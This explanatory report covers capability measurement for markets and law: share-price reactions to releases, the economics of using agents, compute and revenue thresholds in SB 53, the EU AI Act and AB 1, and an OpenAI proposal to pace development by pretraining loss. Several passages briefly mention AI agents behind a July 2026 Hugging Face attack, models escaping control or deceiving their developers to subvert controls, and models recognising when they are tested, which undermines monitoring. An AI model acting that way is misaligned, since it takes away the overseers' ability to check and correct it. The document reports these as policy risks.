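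US securities law requires listed companies to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, but it prescribes no scale of AI capability, so each company decides how to describe its own progress. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its planned share sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on expected rather than observed progress. This information is important to investors, but they could not use it to rank Anthropic against a competitor with a different threshold or none.

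Investors often pay for growth that hasn't happened yet. CAISI notes that Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by July. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, so the July valuation was about 620 times its annual revenue. Revenue had doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, annual revenue would take about six years to reach a tenth of the July valuation.

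### Do scores move share prices?

A company valued in this way could lose much of its value when a strong rival appears. Taboga compared the market's reactions to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both scored close to the best American models when they came out.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
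| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba (Chinese conglomerate) | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Z.ai | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −17.1% |

The overall falls were almost the same, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output *tokens* (the pieces of text a model writes), while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, so investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million, which was half the price of a leading OpenAI model but still not cheap. Taboga interprets its release as news of another top supplier, which was worst for companies that sold little besides similar models.

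He does not claim that the releases caused all of these changes. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods, and during the second, chip shares fell more broadly and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran. The fear about chips has so far been wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked at many releases together. They tracked the weekly growth of AI use using 380 trillion tokens of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, and measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with that growth. In the five days around a release by a leading developer, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard influences on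 share prices reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Reactions to other developers' releases were smaller. Investors seem to respond to frontier releases, but a release brings new prices, products and publicity as well as new scores.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, comes closer to testing the scores themselves. He studied US bond yields around 47 AI model releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. He found no meaningful difference in the reaction by a model's score on LMArena, where users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, or by how far the model was behind the leader. The sample is small, and bond yields reflect the whole economy, so scores may still matter for individual companies. A better test would use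 share prices on days when an independent evaluator publishes a surprising score for a model already on sale, because the product and its price would not change that day.

### Do scores move purchases?

Better models tend to cost more. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in 20 models, found a correlation of 0.69 between a model's score and the logarithm of its price, so the score accounts for about half of the variation in log price. The exceptions are large. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.340 at $0.42 per million tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213 at $5.00.

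Many buyers also ignore cheap models with good scores. According to a study that Taboga cites, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models averaged $0.23 and achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was more capable than any earlier open model, but CAISI found that people downloaded it only a tenth as often in its first month as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1 in its first month.

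Estimates of how buyers respond to price differ widely. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. The first figure comes from a trend line across different models, and expensive models are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. The second figure is therefore probably a better guide to what happens when a seller cuts its price. Large savings can lead buyers to switch models. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 64% in January 2025, although their total use had grown nearly fortyfold.

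### When using AI pays

Suppose a task costs $100 by hand. An AI attempt costs $5, and a person needs $20 worth of time to check the result. If the attempt fails, somebody does the task by hand after all. With a success rate of p, the expected cost is

5 + 20 + (1 − p) × 100

The average cost is below $100 only if p is above 25%. An agent that succeeds 21% of the time brings it to $104, so the company should keep working by hand. At 41%, the cost falls to $84. These success rates are roughly the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, so the company's decision could depend on which of these two leading models it considers.

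The success rate needed is the cost of an attempt plus the cost of checking, divided by the cost of doing the task by hand. In this example, the cost of checking matters much more than the price of the model. If the AI were free, the company would still need a success rate of 20%. If checking cost $40, the company would need 45%, and neither agent would be worth using.

Checkers also miss some failures. Suppose they miss one in ten, and each one that reaches a customer costs $1,000. The 41% agent fails 59 times in 100 attempts, and about 6 of those get through. The average cost rises from $84 to about $137, so even the better agent loses money. It would break even if a missed failure cost about $370.

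An agent with a low average success rate can still be profitable for some kinds of work. For example, the 21% agent might succeed on 65% of sound-editing jobs, which make up a fifth of the work, and on 10% of everything else. A company that gave it only the sound editing would save $40 per job. But retrying a failed job saves money only if the chance of success is still above 25%, and jobs the agent has already failed are probably harder than average.

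The $5 is also hard to estimate from a price list alone. Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it uses a lot of them. Running the same set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the real saving was 29%. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast, according to Taboga.

### Who keeps the savings

At a 41% success rate, the company saves $16 per task. If it costs $8,000 to connect the agent to the company's files, set its permissions and retrain the staff, the company recovers the money after 500 tasks. By then another vendor may be selling a better model. Costs like these help explain why adoption can trail far behind test scores.

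The seller's income depends on competition. A seller with the only 41% agent could charge up to $21 per attempt. If a rival offered an equally good agent for $5, the buyer would keep the other $16. Something similar has happened across the industry. The price of a given level of measured intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues. An investor who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve could therefore still lose money on the company that improves it.

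Taboga argues that profits will go to companies that own what customers need besides the model, such as software tools, servers, existing customer relationships and a contract that a bank's lawyers will accept. Moonshot had a model near the top of the rankings in July 2026, but within days it had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop AI models alongside many other businesses, barely lost value that week. This fits his argument, though a few share prices over two days can't prove it.

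### Buying by the score

A common scale makes it harder for sellers to mislead buyers. DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look six months more advanced than CAISI's tests did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Few buyers could have discovered these gaps themselves, but one public agency can test models on behalf of all of them.

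Once contracts and share prices depend on a scale, however, developers will work to raise their scores on it. One cheap way is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Taboga notes that this can bring the copy's benchmark scores close to the original's without teaching the copy to recover from its own mistakes, which long tasks require. An investor who valued the two models' developers by these scores would overpay for a stake in the copy's developer. Private tests such as PortBench offer some protection, but outsiders can't check them for faulty questions.

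Buyers can manage the risk if they use the common scale only to draw up a shortlist and then pay for results. In the example above, a company could pay only for work that passes its check. It could afford up to $51 for each accepted piece from the 41% agent, but less than $5 from the 21% agent. The weaker agent would earn at most $1 per attempt but cost $5 to run, so its seller would have no reason to bid, whatever score it advertised. The buyer and seller would still need to agree on who decides whether work passes.

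Payment by results is less useful to a research council, which has to choose projects years before anyone knows how they turn out, or to a government deciding on export controls. Both have more reason to pay for independent measurement.

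## Thresholds that decide which models a law covers

A legislature has to say in advance who must obey a law, and it usually does this with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts more scrutiny on everyone above it. Governor Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It sorts the quantities a legislature could use into four kinds, each with a precedent from another field of law.

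| Threshold based on | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Employers with ten or fewer staff need not keep some US injury records |
| The cost of development | Computation used in training | Clean Air Act permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in US children's products |
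| The impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

Any threshold treats nearly identical cases differently. US law gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, though the failure of a bank with $249 billion would do about as much damage. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that a threshold has to use something measurable, even where nobody can fully measure the underlying risk. They advise legislators to start from a quantity that fits the law's purpose.

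The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Legislators in California and elsewhere mostly based their thresholds on computation, although a capability threshold seems the natural choice for risks that depend on what a model can do.

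SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. As far as possible, the definitions should let a developer tell before training whether the law will cover its model, and the answer should be simple to work out and possible for outsiders to verify.

Training compute does well on the first two, since a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is also harder to dispute than a benchmark score. Experts could argue in court about the right scaffold or effort setting for a benchmark, but a regulator with access to the developer's records can check which chips were used and for how long.

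A regulator who can demand a developer's records can easily verify a model's training compute, but journalists and researchers have to guess. According to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

### What the legal texts require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, this class includes models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to establish directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, but may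 argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmarks and other capability evaluations, and the numbers of business and individual users. The item on benchmarks covers how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The annex does not name any benchmark or set a pass mark. It does set a figure for business users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission can change both the 10^25 figure and the annex by delegated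 act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

SB 53 covers a general-purpose model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the model can do. Developers cannot rebut this classification, and the law gives regulators no list of other criteria to apply. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, also applies only to large developers.

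A valuable company can therefore count as small. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that investors valued at $65 billion in July 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. An American company with the same revenue could train the largest model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. An earlier draft of the bill set the limit at $100 million. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

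New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 and, since amendments in 2026, uses the same revenue figure. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, with requirements on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

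California may soon change its thresholds. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill's text. The strongest duties, including hosting evaluators placed in the company by the state, would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). This spending test would close the gap for companies with large budgets and little revenue.

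| Rule | Compute line | Size test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, which the developer can contest | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| California AB 1 (proposed) | 10^25 | More than $100 million a year on frontier research and development |

Congress could override the state rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

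A legislature could set a different compute threshold for each kind of model, because a model that designs proteins can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

### Which models fall on which side

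On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer. The models below that figure included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. When California passed SB 53, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and most people assumed that these would include the most capable ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish thinks that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms rather than more compute, and that a rule based only on 10^26 operations could miss strong models.

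Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure on the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so these models are below its threshold.

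McCandlish did not name the models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of leading models from prices and hardware, guesses in a reply to backslashN that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 and that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. He had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26. If his new guess is right, even a well-informed outsider had wrongly placed Opus 4.5 to 4.8 above California's threshold.

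Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because at least some of its models seem to exceed 10^26 training operations. But most of SB 53's duties depend on the particular model. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below that threshold, and the law encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving one. Whistleblower protection is broader and includes employees who warn of catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's smaller models. Anthropic publishes detailed system cards anyway, so the public has probably lost little information so far. Another company with an equally efficient model could legally publish much less.

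The table shows how four examples compare with the two lines.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About 9.4 × 10^26 (estimate) | Yes | Yes |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | Probably, in many cases | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is the highest in Epoch AI's database, according to Our World in Data. Meta published the figure for Llama. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each piece of text. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

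6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Llama took more than eleven times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 but scored lower on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report. DeepSeek R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, is DeepSeek-V3 with further reinforcement learning, which added only a small fraction to the total compute. So the EU's presumption applies to Llama but not to R1, though R1 scored close to the best American models when it came out. The Commission could designate a model like R1 under Annex XIII. California's officials have no such power, and even AB 1's lower threshold would not cover R1, because it would be three times the compute R1 took.

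Another gap arises when more than one company trains a model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and lets anyone download it, and a start-up then spends 2 × 10^25 on further training, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the 10^26 threshold, and neither company has done that alone. On a literal reading, no company would have any duties for the model. The gap would be smaller under AB 1's threshold, because both companies would be above 10^25.

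### Would a lower line have caught the Hugging Face attack?

According to IT之家, McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold for SB 53's failure to cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. That could mean the compute threshold or the definition of a reportable incident.

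The definition was probably an obstacle regardless of compute, since most of its categories require actual harm. The only exception is for a model that deceives its own developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the agents' conduct did not fit that category, a threshold of 10^25 would have made little difference under the same definition. Bauer-Kahan's bill lowers the threshold and widens the definition to include losses of control like those of last summer. The wider definition may well be the more important change.

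### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually want them only to decide which developers must test their models and report the results to the government, so that officials have better evidence for later decisions. These failures matter less for that purpose than they would if a threshold had to identify dangerous models. A hospital can similarly use age to decide which patients to screen, although many older people are healthy and some younger ones are ill.

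A threshold of this kind should miss few dangerous models, even if it covers many harmless ones. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork. If a dangerous model is below it, the government may not learn about the model until something goes wrong. This argument favours 10^25 over 10^26, but only if the duties just above the threshold are light, because expensive duties would remove the main justification for setting it low.

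McCandlish takes a similar position. He still considers compute an important basis for AI development, but he wants regulators to consider capabilities and the pace of AI-assisted research as well. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He says the change may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient. He admits he can't see their figures, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to have published its own.

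The investor David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that pace, a company whose largest run today is 10^24 operations would reach 10^25 in about 19 months.

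Sacks is right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover many more companies in time, but it need not burden them all equally. Under AB 1, the start-up with the $14 million training run would have to report serious incidents and assess its model for catastrophic risk, but it would avoid the strongest duties unless it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research. That seems a reasonable compromise if the assessment can be short for a model that is obviously far less capable than the leading ones. His objection would be much stronger if every start-up had to commission months of expert trials.

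Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Nesov guesses that improvements in 2026 cut the operations Anthropic would need for a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 by a factor of about three, from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take 10^25 about two years later. California's proposed tenfold reduction would then make up for roughly two years of progress.

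A fixed threshold can therefore become too broad and too narrow at the same time. It covers more mediocre models as computing gets cheaper, and misses more capable ones as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the clear scope that the 10^26-operation threshold and the revenue test give SB 53, but concedes that the definition of a frontier model could be better. Clear scope helps the companies that have to comply, but it benefits the public less once several of the best models are exempt.

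### Defining the frontier by capability

The EU and California both use fixed numbers to identify the most advanced models, a group that changes as new models are released. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and SB 53's annual review is supposed to keep its definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A law could use that comparison directly and cover any model close enough to the best.

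*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in its proposal for independent audits of AI companies. It counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it performs at a level "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". An efficient model like DeepSeek R1 would count, however little compute it took. An old, inefficient model would stop counting once it fell more than a year behind, without any change to the definition.

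There is more than one way to measure "a year behind" on a broad index, and the choice can change which models a law covers. In November 2026, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 174, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3. One method is to find when the best models first passed Kimi K3's score. They did so in March 2026, so Kimi K3 was about eight months behind in November and counted as frontier. Another is to subtract a typical year's progress, about 15 points, from the record. That puts the boundary at 159, and Kimi K3 falls just below it. The two methods disagree because the latest record was above the trend. Kimi K3's 90% range, from 154.7 to 159.7, includes the boundary, so under the second method its legal status would depend partly on noise.

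Looking up dates is the safer method, because it doesn't assume equal steps on the scale. But Kimi K3 would then stop being a frontier model in March 2027 without becoming any less capable. If it could help someone attack a power station before then, it still could afterwards, and the danger would fall only if defences had improved. The California Legislature acknowledged a related problem in SB 53's findings, where it warned that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

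The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023, began with a much narrower definition. It described frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this covers only a model that is more capable than every existing model. A close second would not qualify, and a leading model would stop qualifying once a better one came out. A law with the same wording would exempt almost every powerful model in use, though the definition may be adequate for an association that studies the newest risks.

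Companies get much less warning under either relative definition than under a compute threshold. A developer can't know before training how its model will score or what its rivals will release in the meantime. It may not know the current state of the art either, because the leading laboratories have stronger, unreleased models. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a duty that begins with training, but hardly matters for voluntary audits, which a company can arrange after seeing its own results.

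Legislators could avoid some of these problems by setting an absolute limit on a specific ability, like the limit on lead in children's products. In the joint American and British test of Kimi K3, the best models took full control of a program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. A law about cyberattacks could cover any model that succeeded at least once. Kimi K3 would then be exempt, although it was close enough to the leaders to count as frontier when Moonshot released it in July. Such a law would follow Bommasani and colleagues' advice to match the threshold to the purpose. But a legislature would need a separate test for each danger it worried about, and it could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

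The two approaches can also work in sequence. A law could require developers to notify the government before training a model above a compute threshold, then use a capability test on the finished model to decide which further duties apply. Developers would know early on that they might face those duties, but they wouldn't know for certain until the model was tested.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

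SB 53 already has a second stage of this kind, but it leaves companies to set the capability thresholds. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it uses those assessments to choose safeguards. The framework can have legal force because the state can seek a penalty from a company that fails to comply with its own framework.

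The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach the critical level in self-improvement is to speed up research so much that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. The framework gives the step from the o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. The fraction is precise, but somebody still has to decide whether a new model is as large an advance as o3 was. That is hard to do with existing capability scales, because it requires knowing whether two steps on a scale are equal in size.

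Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in November 2026. The threshold is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

If AI begins to speed up AI research, a much stronger model could arrive soon after the first clear evidence of acceleration. A company that waited for that evidence might have too little time to prepare, which is a good reason to let expectations count. But a forecast is much harder for an outsider to check than a measurement. Two teams at Anthropic could study the same results and disagree about the next six months without either breaking the policy. A less careful company could use the same freedom to decide that it expected nothing unusual.

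Anthropic may also have been cautious in its announcement because it was preparing to sell shares, and investors can sue a company that leaves important risks out of its filing. A privately owned laboratory with the same research results would have less reason to declare that it had passed its own threshold.

A legal threshold can still work if it depends on judgement. Courts often ask whether a risk was foreseeable, and SB 53 uses that word to define catastrophic risk. A judge could read a company's internal forecasts and decide whether its stated expectation was reasonable, but only after the event. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a start-up's lawyer can check it beforehand with a simple calculation. To find out in advance whether the start-up ought to expect its research to accelerate, the lawyer would need something like the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed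 on for AGI and dropped six months later.

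## Limiting the pace of AI development by a shared measure

A threshold in a law such as SB 53 determines which developers have to report, but doesn't limit how strong their models can become. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies hold development back by agreeing on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. The companies would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

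### What Pachocki wants to limit, and why

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the calculation. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the test text, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token beforehand, then averages the results. A token with a probability of 100% adds nothing to the total, one with 50% adds 0.69 and one with 10% adds 2.30. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the right token, and a loss of 0.70 to 50%.

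The loss also measures how far the model could compress the text. A program can store a text in fewer bits if it uses short codes for the tokens to which the model assigns high probability. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the loss is the average length of those codes, apart from a change of units.

Pachocki thinks that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to compress enormous amounts of text, and that developers' other methods mostly harness that intelligence. He therefore expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from better compression. If he is right, loss, which measures how well a model compresses text, could give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, no matter how much of the research AI systems were doing themselves.

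*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's main methods of checking models to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. Many safety checks now rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki gives a successor to this method as an example of a milestone that would justify crossing a limit.

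Loss also has an advantage over training compute because it reflects progress from better algorithms as well as from more computation. A compute threshold misses algorithmic progress, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. For this reason, one commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss much better than compute alone, though they were unsure it was the right basis for a limit.

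Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Companies' loss figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure has no direct link to tests that would tell a developer what to do. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model could help to make a weapon.
- Loss misses any progress made after pretraining.
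- Nobody knows how low it can go. Some text, such as a random password in a computer program, is impossible to predict, so even a perfect model would have some loss.

Pachocki's post leaves open where the limit should be, what exactly would count as reaching the milestone, and who would judge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field would agree on common limits, and linked the idea to the standards that companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026. Several OpenAI employees told critics that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

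### Comparing models that split text differently

Each company has its own *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. One might treat "unpredictable" as a single token, while another splits it into three. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into as well as on how good the predictions are.

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text. (In English, a byte usually holds one letter or space.)

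| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Company B has the lower loss per token, but its model predicted the text slightly worse. B's model made more predictions, and many of them were easy because the end of a word often follows from its beginning. If the industry agreed on a limit of 0.70 per token, B would already have passed it, while A could continue development even though its model is better.

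Davidmanheim reports that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit per token would stop Anthropic earlier. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy. Davidmanheim accepts that the proposal allows for an adjustment, but argues that a company acting in good faith wouldn't leave its rivals to explain why they need one.

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens solves this problem. The text has 1,000 bytes however a company splits it, so company A correctly ranks ahead. Dividing by bytes also stops a developer from raising its reported loss by switching to longer tokens.

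Loss per byte is comparable only if every company uses the same text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December 2026, measured with Anthropic's own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that readers can therefore compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Even if companies shared a text, the result would depend on its content. A model trained mostly on computer code would do well on code and worse on medical notes, so the choice of text could decide which company reached the limit first. The text would also have to stay secret, or it could end up in the training data.

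Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. That seems right for the technical work, but agreeing on the mixture of texts might take longer, since each company could work out which mixture suited it.

### How fast the loss has been falling

OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. It measured them all on the same code from its own software, which it had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two connected straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI hasn't released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

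If loss was about 0.90 in February 2026, reaching a limit near 0.70 would have taken another nine years at the old pace. At the new pace, it would take about 15 months, until around May 2027. It could happen sooner, because Mowshowitz notes that the internal model is already well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A forecast like this relies heavily on a steep line covering only about nine months. Cotra and colleagues discuss what additional data would help interpret the line. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of text to test on.

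OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, the measured loss understates the improvement between those two models, and the old pace was faster than 0.022 a year. The steep fall since February 2026 would still need another explanation, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

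A different mixture of training data could explain some of it. Raschka suggests that working out how much code to include is one of the unexciting improvements still available in pretraining. Adding more code would probably lower a model's loss on a code test, even if the model became no better at predicting anything else. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

Even if the measurements are sound, a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. The two have often moved separately. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing at the time. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Tracking only loss would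 have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

### The weaker model that a limit would have stopped

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and the idea of shared measures, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. They combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those scores are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's own. The last column shows what would have happened under an imaginary limit of 0.89.

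| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

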